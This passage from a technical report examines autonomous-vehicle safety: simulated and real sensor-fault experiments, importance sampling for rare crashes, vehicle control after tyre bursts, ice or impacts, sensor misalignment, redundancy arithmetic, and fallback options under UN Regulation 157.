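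Lost beams and circuit noise did less harm than other lidar faults. Tian and colleagues suggest this is because the software can adapt as a sensor slowly ages. Their experiment can't support that explanation, because each fault appeared in a short scenario that left no time for gradual adaptation. A simpler explanation is that the remaining beams still measured distances correctly.

The researchers also tried to reproduce some of the simulated violations on a real car running Apollo, with cardboard boxes in place of other road users. They covered parts of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, moved the lidar by hand and shone a bright light at both sensors. On average, they reproduced 60% of the selected violations for the covered lens, 62% for the confetti, 80 to 82% for the moved lidar and 92% for the light. This is unusually good evidence that simulated failures can also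 happen on a real car. But the researchers selected only cases that had failed in simulation, so the test doesn't measure how many cases that passed in simulation would have failed on the road.

### One network that drives from both sensors

In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested single networks that turn camera and lidar data directly into a path. They ran the networks in the CARLA simulator on 36 routes averaging 1.5 km, and corrupted the camera, the lidar or both throughout each route with faults such as mud, motion blur or a blocked sector of the lidar's view.

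Their own network, VG-SAF, estimates an unreliability value V for each small area of the camera and lidar data. It multiplies the features from that area by e^(−ηV), where η is a learned positive number, which reduces the influence of a muddy patch without discarding the rest of the image. It then gives more weight to whichever sensor seems to be working better.

The researchers scored each run with CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each collision, red-light violation or other infraction. The table gives this score, with the percentage of the route completed in brackets.

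| Network | Camera corrupted | Lidar corrupted | Both corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for both sensors | 14.7 (68.5%) | 16.2 (71.8%) | 10.8 (62.3%) |
| TransFuser, an earlier fused network | 32.1 (84.6%) | 36.4 (88.7%) | 24.5 (77.4%) |
| VG-SAF | 42.6 (91.2%) | 44.9 (92.5%) | 38.2 (86.8%) |

This comparison covers only corrupted runs, so it shows which network performs best under a fault but not how much the fault lowers the score. VG-SAF scored highest in all three conditions, but scores varied by 5 to 7 points between the three repetitions, so no single lead is conclusive. VG-SAF was also trained on the same families of faults, though on other routes and often at lower severities. Even with VG-SAF, the car committed enough infractions to halve its score.

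TransFuser scored slightly lower with a corrupted camera than with a corrupted lidar, whereas Apollo did far worse with lidar faults than with camera faults. Tao and colleagues attribute TransFuser's result to its heavier reliance on the camera in cities. Which sensor matters most therefore depends partly on the software, so a result for one system may not apply to another with the same sensors.

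VG-SAF's unreliability estimate rose to at least 3.2 times its normal level for 12 of the 13 kinds of fault, but only to 1.1 times for a colour shift. Although the tested shift was mild, a colour fault made Apollo misread traffic lights, and a network whose estimate barely rises for such a fault could make the same mistake without warning.

### Perception errors whatever their cause

A missed car has the same effect on the planner whether the cause is fog, a failed lidar or a badly trained detector. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) therefore altered the planner's list of detected vehicles instead of the sensors. In each of 18,356 simulated runs, a car had to find a gap and cross a street where five other vehicles had the right of way.

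The researchers report how each error changed the odds of a collision. The percentages below follow from those figures.

| Injected error | Odds relative to no injected error | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.3% |
| Vehicle missed | 5.20 | 6.3% |
| Whole region unseen | 4.92 | 6.0% |
| Vehicles' directions rotated | 2.52 | 3.2% |
| Nonexistent vehicle added | 2.23 | 2.8% |
| Information delayed | 1.81 | 2.3% |
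| Vehicles' distances wrong | 1.46 (not significant) | 1.9% |

A delay of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. The other vehicles reached 54 km/h, and at that speed they travel almost 9 m during the longer delay.

The percentages understate the danger of an error when one is present. In half of the runs with the injection tool switched on, a random draw at the start decided whether there would be an error, with a probability between 1% and 50%. About 82% of those runs therefore had no error. If these error-free runs collided at the normal rate of 1.3%, roughly a fifth of the runs with a lasting error ended in a collision.

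The same calculation makes another result doubtful. In that half of the runs, the car's closest distance to another vehicle averaged 1.73 m less than the 8.62 m without injection. If only 18% of the runs contained an error, those runs would have had to come an average of 9.5 m closer to produce this difference. That is more than the whole distance, so something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision figures look more reliable, because the odds of a collision stayed close to normal when errors were rare and rose as errors became more common.

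The effects also depended heavily on the layout of this one intersection. Rotating the vehicles' positions 25 degrees to the right raised the odds of a collision sevenfold, while rotating them to the left made no clear difference. Errors involving the third crossing vehicle reduced the odds of a collision to about a quarter of the usual level. The ranking of errors could easily change at another intersection.

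### The curse of rarity

All these experiments introduce danger deliberately. Ordinary traffic contains so little danger that neither testers nor learning algorithms learn much from it. Henry Liu and fellow researcher Shuo Feng call this problem the "curse of rarity."

Human drivers in Waymo's areas have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, or one per 265,000 miles, which is some 8,800 hours of driving at 30 mph. A system that makes ten decisions a second would make about 320 million in that time. If only the last five seconds before the crash matter, 50 of those decisions are relevant, or one in 6.4 million.

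Driving data with very few crashes are nearly useless for learning what causes crashes. A network learns by comparing actions that turned out well with actions that turned out badly, and it adjusts slightly after each batch of examples. If a batch contains no crash, the network has no crash to compare with safe driving. When a crash does appear, its effect on the network can get lost among random variations in millions of uneventful moments.

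Importance sampling is a faster way to measure rare dangers. Testers make a dangerous event more common than it really is, then weight each result to correct for this. The weight is the event's real probability divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the automated car crashes in one of every 100 such cases. The true rate is then one crash per million encounters, and testers would need about 100 million ordinary encounters to see 100 crashes. If they make the other driver cut in half the time, 20,000 encounters contain 10,000 cut-ins and about 100 crashes. To correct for the extra cut-ins, they weight each crash by (1/10,000) / (1/2), or 0.0002. The estimated rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, which is also one in a million, but the test uses one five-thousandth as many encounters.

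The method works well only if the testers have made the right events more common. In this example, a crash without a cut-in would have a weight of about 2, ten thousand times that of a crash with one, so a single such crash would raise the estimate a hundredfold. If these crashes are possible but none occurs in the test, the estimate will be too low, and the testers will not be able to tell from the results.

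Long drives add another difficulty because the weights from successive decisions multiply. If each of 200 decisions changes the weight by a factor of 1.1 in the same direction, the final weight differs from 1 by a factor of almost 200 million, and a few runs can then dominate the estimate.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2023) addressed both problems in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error using rewards, to teach the surrounding traffic when and how to challenge the car under test. They removed uncritical moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, so that the network learned from moments when its choices mattered. During a test, the other vehicles drive normally except at critical moments, when dangerous manoeuvres become more likely, so most weights stay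 at 1. The researchers found that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also tried the method with a real car on test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic.

DriveFI also concentrates on critical moments and can find weaknesses that engineers should fix. Unlike the weighted method, it does not weight its results by how often each fault occurs, so it cannot estimate a crash rate.

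### Generated worlds

To simulate a strange event, programmers used to build each object and street by hand or reconstruct scenes from recorded drives. World models, neural networks that generate what a vehicle would sense next, can produce scenes that no car has recorded. In February 2026, Waymo announced one based on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind. It generates matching camera and lidar data, and engineers can change a scene by describing what they want. Waymo's examples included a tornado and an elephant on the road.

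In the announcement, Waymo relied on such examples and did not say how closely the simulated driving results match those on real roads. For common scenes, it could check this by generating a copy of a recorded drive and comparing how its software behaves in each. Accuracy is hardest to check for the rare scenes that make the model useful, such as an encounter with an elephant, because there are few or no recordings to compare with. A generated elephant can look convincing and still produce the wrong lidar echoes from its wet skin or move in a way that no real elephant would.

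### From simulated faults to real roads

Simplified sensor models are a weakness of most fault experiments. Matos acknowledges that fog and rain make lidar points disappear and create false ones, but the noise in the experiment moved every point by a random amount. When Tian and colleagues replaced their own fault models with simpler patterns from an existing benchmark, overexposure caused violations in 9.6 scenarios instead of 28.1, and misalignment of both sensors caused them in 52.5 instead of 95.9. They take the higher numbers as a sign that their method is more effective. But a fault model that finds more failures is not necessarily more realistic, and without measurements from real damaged sensors, it is hard to tell which figures are closer to the truth.

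The experiments also don't account for how often each fault occurs. Suppose a lidar is badly tilted for one hour in every 10,000 hours of driving, while a camera has raindrops on its lens 5% of the time. Using Tian and colleagues' figures of 95.0 and 10.2 scenarios, the raindrops would cause over 50 times as many violations, even though the tilt is far more dangerous while it lasts. These fault rates are invented. Public data on real ones are scarce, though operators could supply some from their maintenance records.

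Another reason for caution is that none of these experiments tested the software that Waymo or another robotaxi company runs today. Jha and colleagues used Apollo 3.0, and Matos used an old version of Autoware. Commercial vehicles usually have more sensors and more thorough monitoring, so they would probably avoid a collision under some of the faults that led to one here. But their software is also more complex and may fail in ways that the open-source systems cannot.

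Simulated road users may not behave like real ones, so the results could overstate or understate the risk of a crash. A real driver may brake or swerve to avoid a car with a faulty sensor that pulls out, but may also be following too closely when that car suddenly stops. In Matos's experiment, a car that stopped before reaching its destination counted as having failed safely, but the same stop on a motorway could cause a crash if a truck were 20 m behind.

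## Vehicle control after a breakdown, a loss of grip or an impact

A driving system controls the car through four tyres, each touching the road over an area about the size of a hand. If a tyre bursts, the road turns icy, or another vehicle hits the car and sets it spinning, the car can leave its planned path even with perfect sensors. The software then has a second or two, often less, to notice and respond.

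### Predicting the car's motion

To choose a steering angle, the controller has to predict how the car will respond. The simplest model treats the car as a bicycle, with one front and one rear wheel, and gives its turning rate as

r = vδ/L

where v is speed, δ is the angle of the front wheels in radians and L is the distance between the axles. With L = 2.8 m and a speed of 25 m/s, one degree of steering turns the car by about 9 degrees a second.

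This assumes the tyres roll exactly where they point. But a tyre produces sideways force only when it travels at a slight angle, called the slip angle, to the direction it points. The force rises in proportion to this angle, peaks near the limit of grip and then falls as the tyre slides (Ilie, Cabral and Givigi, 2026, *Race to Recovery*). Many controllers include slip angles but assume the force stays proportional to them, which works well until the tyres slide.

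A car travelling at 25 m/s needs a sideways acceleration of 3.9 m/s² to turn at 9 degrees a second. If ice limits that acceleration to 2 m/s², the car can turn at only about 4.6 degrees a second and runs wide of the bend, even though its wheels point the right way.

Other events make the prediction wrong in different ways. A burst tyre loses most of its sideways stiffness and drags on one side of the car. A failing steering motor turns the wheels less than the controller commanded. A collision can spin the car without any steering, and the car then no longer moves in the direction its wheels point. *Post impact stability control for road vehicles* identifies this and the limit on tyre force as difficulties.

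Grip is also hard to know in advance. Kobayashi, Weber and Gerdes (2024) point out in *Trajectory Planning Using Tire Thermodynamics for Automated Drifting* that it changes considerably with tyre temperature, though planners usually treat it as constant. Their car followed its planned drifts more precisely when they added temperature to the model.

### What braking takes from steering

A tyre's braking force F_x and sideways force F_y share one limit:

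√(F_x² + F_y²) ≤ μF_z

μ is the grip between tyre and road, and F_z is the load pressing the tyre down. For a whole car on a level road, this roughly means that the combined acceleration from braking and cornering has a fixed limit. The table uses a limit of 9 m/s² for a dry road, about what police measured on the dry road in Tempe, and 3 m/s² for a slippery one.

| Share of the limit used for braking | Left for cornering, dry (m/s²) | Left for cornering, slippery (m/s²) |
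|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 7.8 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Braking at half the limit reduces the maximum cornering force by only 13%, but going from 90% to 100% of the limit removes more than 40% of that maximum. A car that has to slow down and swerve at once can therefore gain a lot of cornering force by easing off the brakes slightly. On the slippery road, a car taking a bend with a radius of 300 m at 25 m/s needs 2.1 m/s² of lateral acceleration, which leaves about 2.2 m/s² for braking. If the plan relies on braking at the full 3 m/s², the car will either leave its lane or stop later than planned.

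### Noticing a fault and working around it

Fault-tolerant control starts by comparing a car's predicted motion with its measured motion. Suppose the steering motor delivers only half the commanded angle, a fault that *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) tested in simulation. At 25 m/s, the controller commands one degree and predicts that the car will turn at 9 degrees per second, but the gyroscope measures about 4.5.

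That is almost the same reading as on the ice, but the remedies differ. Doubling the command makes up for a weak motor, whereas on ice it only pushes the front tyres further past their peak grip. A sensor on the steering can identify the cause, because the wheels have turned the full degree on ice but only half of it with a weak motor.

The controller then shifts the work to parts that still function. If the steering fails completely, it can turn the car by braking the wheels on one side. The braking force acts about 0.8 m from the car's centre line, while the steering force acts at the front axle, about 1.4 m ahead of the centre of gravity. Each unit of braking force therefore turns the car a little over half as strongly as the same steering force, and braking also uses up grip. Vehicles that can drive and steer each wheel separately, such as the heavy off-road machines in *Fault-Tolerant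 Control for System Availability and Continuous Operation* (2025), have more options than an ordinary car.

*Functional Architecture and Implementation of an Autonomous Emergency Steering System* (2022) reports a test in which a real car made an evasive lane change by steering, by braking the wheels on one side, or by both. When braking, the controller first used the left wheels, then mainly the right ones to straighten the car in the next lane, and the car slowed at about 4 m/s². The researchers concluded that braking alone could make the lane change. This supports using braking as a backup for steering, but no part of the car had failed in the test.

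The survey *Actuator Fault-Tolerant Vehicle Motion Control* (2021) describes how braking or driving a single front wheel can turn the front wheels when the steering motor has failed. In the evasive-steering test car, however, uneven front braking turned the steering towards the side with less braking, which works against the turn that the braking produces. The controller therefore has to account for the car's geometry.

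Finally, the car slows down. The sideways force needed to take a given bend is proportional to the square of the speed, so at half the speed the car needs only a quarter of the force, and even badly weakened steering may be enough.

How well a stability system can control a car after a tyre burst depends on which tyre fails. *A Fuzzy Control Algorithm for the Electronic Stability Program* (2011) concludes that a specially designed system could prevent a spin after a rear burst and keep the car within 1 m of its path at speeds below 250 km/h. After a front burst, it could prevent a spin and halve the path error, but the car would still hit the roadside barrier. This difference makes sense because the front tyres steer the car. The 1 m figure is harder to believe at speeds near 250 km/h without a test on real roads.

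The weakest step is probably identifying the fault. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) finds that most methods assume ideal fault detection and actuators. Real detection can be badly wrong. Cruise's software, for example, attributed the resistance from a person under the car to a faulty wheel-speed sensor. Duplicate steering and braking hardware reduces the need to improvise control after a failure, but it can't restore lost grip.

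### Catching a slide

Ordinary stability control compares a car's expected and measured motion, and brakes individual wheels when the two differ. *Stability Control for Real World Testing in Autonomous Racing* (Pitschi, Sagmeister et al., 2026) presents a version built for a full-size race car with nobody on board. When the rear of the car starts to slide out, the system brakes one front wheel to turn the car back. It doesn't use the rear brakes because the sliding rear tyres can't supply any more force. The system also countersteers, reducing the steering angle by the difference between the rear and front slip angles. Countersteering can act sooner, since the steering responds in about 30 milliseconds and the brakes in about 150.

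In simulation, the researchers cut the rear tyres' grip by 20% and set a demanding pace. Without the system, the car spun in the first turn. With countersteering alone, it spun in the last turn. It finished the lap with braking alone and with both. The real car then spent about 40 hours on a track in Abu Dhabi without a spin or crash. It cornered at up to 29.5 m/s², three times the acceleration of gravity. A race car can corner this hard because the air flowing over it adds to the load on its tyres.

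Once on the track, too much throttle out of a left turn started a spin, and both parts of the system intervened to stop it. This is strong evidence that the method works on a real vehicle, but weaker evidence of how much the system helped, because the real tests included no comparison without it. A circuit that a team has driven for weeks is also much more predictable than a road with a patch of black ice.

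Stability control is mainly designed to stop a slide from developing. Ilie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to recover a car that is already sliding badly. They first trained a network to race in a simulator, where it learned by trial and error to drift, or hold a controlled slide. They then trained it to return the car to a straight path. The network recovered from 109 of 294 simulated slides, compared with 95 for a network trained only to race, 94 for one trained only to recover, 43 for a controller that plans ahead with a tyre model and 38 for a simple path-following controller.

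The researchers repeated the test with a real one-tenth-scale car, fitting smooth plastic covers to its tyres to reduce grip. Recorded commands sent the car into a slide, and then one of two controllers took over.

| Typical slide at takeover | Path-following controller | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 6° sideways, rotating at 45° a second | 21 of 30 recovered | 30 of 30 |
| 19° sideways, rotating at 92° a second | 4 of 30 | 28 of 29 |
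| 28° sideways, rotating at 120° a second | 0 of 30 | 15 of 30 |

The network is clearly better than the path-following controller, but the comparison favours it because the controller could only steer and not change speed. The network also relied on a motion-capture system in the room to measure the car's position and sliding angle, which no road car has. The track was 2.2 m wide, equivalent to 22 m at full scale, or about six motorway lanes, so many of these recoveries would have ended against a barrier or another car on a real road.

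### Avoiding a second collision

An impact can create a worse slide than any of these within a tenth of a second. If a 1,500 kg car with a typical resistance to rotation (2,500 kg m²) takes a sideways blow of 2,000 newton-seconds, 2 m behind its centre of gravity, it starts to spin at about 92 degrees a second. On a dry road, the front tyres could stop the spin in roughly 0.4 s, after the car had turned 18 degrees. With a third of the grip, they would need 1.2 s and the car would turn 55 degrees. A brake delay of 150 milliseconds adds 14 degrees. Hard braking uses up force that could counter the spin, so releasing some of the brakes first can help.

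*Post-Collision Trajectory Restoration for a Single-track Ackermann Vehicle* (2026) simulated a sideways blow that pushed a car off its path. The car returned to its path when its steering and drive force were controlled. Without that control, it continued parallel to the path, which could put it in the wrong lane on a real road. Ilie and colleagues mention an earlier simulation in which a trained network steadied a car after a high-speed rear-end collision, but its developers compared the network only with taking no action.

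The benefit of braking after an impact is easier to estimate, because investigators have reconstructed thousands of real crashes. In *Safety Benefit Evaluation of Secondary Collision Mitigation Braking*, Vitet and Schebdat studied 24,333 cars in a German crash database for General Motors. The 21.5% of cars that had more than one impact accounted for 53% of the deaths. About 1.2 people died per 100 cars in single crashes of medium severity, compared with about 7.9 when a second impact of medium severity followed the first. Some of that difference may be due to harder first impacts, since "medium" covers any change in speed from 18 to 56 km/h.

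Vitet and Schebdat then calculated how often automatic braking would have stopped the car before the worst later event, which could be another collision, a rollover, or hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The stopping distances in the table are for a car that leaves the first impact at 15 m/s.

| Braking after the first impact | Stopping distance from 15 m/s | Later events avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 g | 38 m | 9% |
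| 0.6 g | 19 m | 29% |
| 1.0 g | 11 m | 55% |

By one estimate, braking at 0.6 g could prevent about 6% of all deaths in the database. The estimate leaves out crashes that braking would make milder but not prevent. But it also assumes that the car can still brake, and a car with a crushed wheel may manage only the lowest braking rate.

Another assumption is that stopping causes almost no new collisions. That is probably true on quiet roads, but *Predictive AEB Activation for Secondary Collision Risk Reduction* (2026) found that emergency braking at some junctions can stop a car where it is exposed to a second crash.

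The logic proposed in *Predictive AEB Activation for Secondary Collision Risk Reduction* takes that risk into account when it applies the brakes.

### Sensors knocked out of line

Even a light impact can turn a sensor slightly on its mount. A one-degree error shifts the measured position of an object 100 m away by 1.7 m, about half a lane, and that of an object 350 m away by 6 m. *Robust Long-Range Perception Against Sensor Misalignment in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that altering a lidar's alignment in software by up to one degree made perception 45% worse at 300 to 400 m.

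Small shifts in sensor alignment can also be dangerous at close range. The German inspection company DEKRA tested three cars with automatic emergency braking (*Correctly adjusted sensors essential for safety*, 2023). With the front camera properly aligned, all three stopped for a stationary target and a pedestrian dummy at 20, 40 and 60 km/h. The testers then turned each camera slightly, not enough to trigger a warning. One car hit the stationary target even at 20 km/h, another avoided it only at 20 and 40 km/h, and the third still stopped at every speed. All three would have hit the pedestrian at 60 km/h.

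DEKRA also shifted a rear radar, as a parking bump might, and the blind-spot warning came too late to prevent a crash. The car's self-diagnosis reported no error. In *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025) list minor impacts among the causes of radar misalignment. When they moved a camera to a similar car with a slightly different windscreen angle, the camera's estimates of a parked car's position were off by a few metres, and the errors were largest at long distances.

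None of these tests involved a collision, so they show how a shifted sensor affects a vehicle but not how often minor crashes shift one. They also used driver assistance systems or single sensors. A robotaxi with several overlapping sensors has more chances to detect a mismatch between them, but the BEVFusion tests showed that fusing misaligned data can be worse than leaving one sensor out.

Several methods check for sensor misalignment while the car is in use. *RLCNet* (2025) compares camera, lidar and radar data, and detects shifts as small as 0.08 degrees and 1.6 cm from two successive frames. In *Cal or No Cal?*, Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues (2025) check only whether a camera and lidar are aligned, which takes less computation than working out the correction. That may be enough after a crash, when the main question is whether the sensors can still be trusted. A wrong automatic correction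 can misalign a good sensor, so *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) tests a safeguard that withholds corrections when confidence in them is unreliable, though only on artificial shifts.

If an impact bends a mount that holds two sensors, their readings can still agree even though both sensors point the wrong way. *FlowCalib* (2026) addresses this by checking a lidar against the car's own motion. When a car drives straight ahead, buildings and parked cars should appear to move straight back. If the lidar has turned by one degree, they also appear to drift sideways by 1.7 cm for every metre driven.

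### Deciding whether to move

The *FlowCalib* check works only while the car is moving, and moving may be the wrong thing to do after a crash. A Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian because it pulled over without establishing where she was. Even turning the front wheels while the car is stationary could injure someone trapped beside them.

A stopped car can still apply its brakes and check the pressure at each wheel, compare its camera and lidar views of the same building, and search its last few seconds of recorded data for anyone who has since disappeared from view. These checks don't show whether a damaged wheel will roll or steer properly, which the car can test only by moving.

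Koopman's rule of waiting for remote staff suits a quiet street, but waiting in a live motorway lane risks the second collision that makes such crashes deadly. If the car has good evidence that nobody is underneath or close by, it could creep towards the shoulder and test its steering and brakes on the way. At 1.5 m/s, it could stop within a metre, given the reaction time and braking assumed for the stalled car. But crossing a busy lane at walking pace is also dangerous, so this makes sense only if the shoulder is next to the car or the traffic behind has already stopped.

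## Redundancy, self-monitoring and fallback: the engineering case for safety

Developers have to decide in advance what a car should do when it is damaged or has lost some of its sensors. They list what could go wrong, design a response to each item, and set out their reasoning and test results in a document called a safety case. Because the reasoning is based on the car's design, a safety case can cover failures that have never happened. It also depends on assumptions, the most important of which is usually that a part and its backup will not fail together.

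### Backups in a Waymo car

Waymo lists backups for most of a driverless car's essential parts. The steering has a second motor with its own controller and power supply. A second braking system can stop the car by itself, and each critical system has an independent source of power. Two inertial units track the car's motion and check each other. If they disagree, the car needs another source to determine which is wrong, such as matching its sensor data to a map, which Waymo's cars also do.

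In the same design, a second computer runs in the background and brings the car to a safe stop if the main one fails. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes a computer built like two independent engines that normally work as one unit. If either develops a fault, the other takes over. Waymo does not say whether the remaining half can finish the trip or only find a place to stop, a difference that matters on a motorway.

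A second computer protects against a burnt-out chip, but if it runs the same software it will make the same mistakes. Two computers running Waymo's faulty August 2025 release would both have driven the car past the school bus. A separate collision-avoidance system is more useful against such errors, because different software is less likely to misjudge the same scene. Waymo's checks for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, and can slow or stop the car if the main system does not respond. Uber had switched off such a system before the Tempe crash.

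Waymo publishes no failure rates for these parts. Outsiders can therefore see that the backups exist, but not how much risk they remove.

### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose two sensors each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any hour. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million. Now suppose that some share β of each sensor's failures comes from a cause that disables both. With p as the chance that one sensor fails, the chance that both fail becomes roughly

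βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers coincidence.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both sensors fail about once in |
|---|---|
| None | 100 million hours |
| 0.09% | 10 million hours |
| 1% | 1 million hours |
| 5% | 200,000 hours |

At 5%, the double failure is about 500 times as frequent as under full independence. Adding a third sensor that is vulnerable to the shared cause barely helps, because it reduces only the chance of independent failures coinciding, which is already tiny.

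The calculation also assumes that the car detects the first failure quickly. If a dead sensor goes undetected for 100 hours, the chance that the other sensor fails in that time is about 1 in 100, not 1 in 10,000.

Weast relies on multiplication of this kind. He proposes two separate sensing channels, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar, each good enough to drive the car alone. In a fused network such as BEVFusion, by contrast, losing one sensor can ruin the result. If each channel has one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours, Weast calculates that both will fail together once in 100 million hours. He calls this 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but it is 2,000 times safer by his own figure for people, one injury crash in 50,000 hours. If the two channels shared 5% of their failures, the car would be only four times safer.

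Weast's target was one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. To meet it, the two channels could share no more than about 0.09% of their failures, or one in 1,100. He points out that a fleet of 100 cars could demonstrate each channel's own failure rate in a few months, but demonstrating such a low shared fraction by ordinary driving would take about 3,300 failures, none of them shared. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that means 33 million hours, about as long as testing the complete system directly. Separate channels still make the car safer, but they don't remove the difficulty of proving it.

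Engineers can shorten that work by testing likely shared causes on purpose. Several are well known.

| Cause | Cameras | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | Blinded | Slightly noisier | Unaffected |
| Darkness | Weakened | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Thick fog | Short range | Short range | Almost unaffected |
| Very heavy rain | Short range | Short range | Shorter range |
| Mud thrown up by a truck | Blocked | Blocked | Weakened |
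| Loss of a shared power supply | No data | No data | No data |
| Impact that bends a shared mount | Wrong direction | Wrong direction | Wrong direction |

Whether two sensors fail independently depends on what causes the failure. Lidar is a good backup for a camera at night but a poor one in fog, where radar is better. Two channels can also fail together because of shared software or data, for example if they rely on the same wrong map, receive the same faulty update, or learn from training data that contain no overturned trucks.

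### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar

Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo and most other robotaxi companies add lidar and radar. Supporters of Tesla's approach argue that people drive with their eyes and roads are built for people, so cameras should be sufficient once the software is good enough. Cameras are also cheap, which lets a company put them on millions of cars and learn from the data. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on computer vision, has argued that every extra type of sensor needs its own parts, calibration and software, and distracts engineers from improving the vision system.

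Human drivers show that driving by sight is possible, but not that current software can do it. They also crash in fog and low sun, so matching them in those conditions would be a modest achievement.

In 2025, Elon Musk objected that lidar and radar make a car less safe because they sometimes disagree with the cameras, and the software then has to decide which reading to use. BEVFusion's results with misaligned sensors showed that such disagreement is a real problem.

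Removing the second sensor removes the warning that something is wrong but doesn't fix the problem. With more than one kind of sensor, the software can also use a rule to settle disagreements, which is impossible with only one kind. Suppose two independent sensors each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and each report a nonexistent one every 100 hours. If the car brakes when either reports an obstacle, it misses one in a million but brakes for nothing every 50 hours. If it brakes only when both agree, needless braking almost disappears, but it misses one obstacle in 500. Better software adjusts how much it trusts each sensor to the conditions, for instance relying more on radar in fog.

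The cost argument has weakened. Waymo (2026) reports that lidar has become much cheaper over five years and now appears in ordinary consumer cars. Its short-range lidars cover the same areas as its cameras and add distance measurements to their images. According to Waymo (2024), the company cut its cameras from 29 on its Jaguars to 13 on its sixth-generation system, which also has four lidars and six radars. That fits the arithmetic of redundancy, since another camera shares most of the weaknesses of those already on the car.

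Crash statistics can't settle the dispute without Tesla's mileage, and Waymo's good record is also partly due to its maps, choice of roads and remote staff. In a Level 2 car, the human driver is supposed to catch what the sensors miss, but Tesla's crashes in poor visibility suggest that drivers are unreliable at this. The case for a second kind of sensor seems much stronger when nobody is watching the road.

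### Noticing that a sensor has got worse

A backup helps only if the car can detect when it is needed. A sensor that stops sending data is easy to notice, but a faulty one that still sends data requires more thorough checks.

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers Level 3 systems on motorways, requires continuous self-checks. It gives the example of a system confirming, after the vehicle starts, that it has detected at least one object as far away as the manufacturer's declared range. Ordinary traffic can provide that object, but detecting a truck in clear air does not prove that the system could detect a pedestrian in fog half an hour later.

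Comparing sensors can reveal faults, such as misalignment, that no sensor shows by itself. The software still has to identify the cause correctly, and Cruise's software wrongly diagnosed a fault in a working wheel-speed sensor.

Image checks look for low contrast, blur or saturated pixels, but a flat grey image could show either fog or a concrete wall. Another method runs several separately trained networks and treats wide disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. But networks trained on the same data can all be wrong with high confidence, which is another common-cause failure.

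Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reliable Virtual Sensing* that faulty sensor readings can stay within the valid range and still mislead. They tested models that estimate a quantity from other sensors' readings, including a race car's sideways speed, which stability control needs and ordinary cars do not measure directly. They corrupted one input at a time with ten kinds of fault, such as a constant offset, a slow drift or a stuck value. Each of the six models, at some setting, did worse than guessing the average from the training data. Three methods of hardening one of the models made it more robust but less accurate with healthy sensors. The tests did not include cameras or lidar, but a slow drift would be just as hard to notice in those sensors.

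Every monitor also needs a threshold. Suppose a lidar is seriously degraded for one minute in every 1,000, and a monitor checks it each minute. The table shows two possible settings over 100,000 minutes of driving, with the lidar degraded for 100 of them.

| Setting | Correct alarms | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% of healthy minutes | 99 | 1 | 999 |
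| Strict: catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.01% of healthy minutes | 80 | 20 | 10 |

With the sensitive setting, ten out of eleven alarms are false because healthy minutes are far more common than degraded ones. A car that stopped at every alarm would stop unnecessarily about once every 100 minutes. With the strict setting, it would drive through a fifth of the degraded minutes at full speed. A sensible compromise is for the car to slow down when an alarm is doubtful and stop only once it is confirmed.

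### Continue, pull over, stop or ask for help

Each fallback needs something that the fault may have taken away.

| Response | What the car needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue more slowly | Enough sensing range to stop in time | The fault is worse than estimated |
| Pull over | Steering, a view to the side and behind, a free space | Hitting someone on the way |
| Stop in the lane | Brakes | A collision from behind, blocked traffic |
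| Ask for help | A mobile connection and free staff | A long wait |

Continuing slowly is often best when a sensor is degraded but the others can still detect the road ahead. It also gives the car time to reach a better place to stop. Stopping in the lane requires the least capability from the car, so it must remain available as a last resort, but the risk lasts until somebody moves the vehicle.

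How hard the automated car brakes matters too. Suppose it is travelling at 25 m/s with another car 25 m behind, whose driver takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the automated car brakes at 4 m/s², the following car gets no closer than about 11 m. If it brakes at 9 m/s², the following car hits it at about 19 m/s (68 km/h). This supports the limit in Regulation 157, under which a vehicle stopping because of a fault should normally aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², although it may brake harder for a severe failure or to avoid a collision.

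Level 3 adds the time the driver needs to take back control. Under the regulation, the system asks the driver to take over and then waits at least 10 seconds before starting to stop by itself, unless the failure is severe. A single failed sensor does not normally count as severe. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 m in those 10 seconds and another 163 m while braking at 4 m/s². It may slow down earlier, but the remaining sensors must be able to guide it for up to about half a kilometre.

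Remote help works best when the car is already somewhere safe. If the car has stopped in a bad place, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lets remote staff ask it to drive itself to a better spot nearby at up to 6 km/h, if it can do so safely.

### What the standards ask of developers

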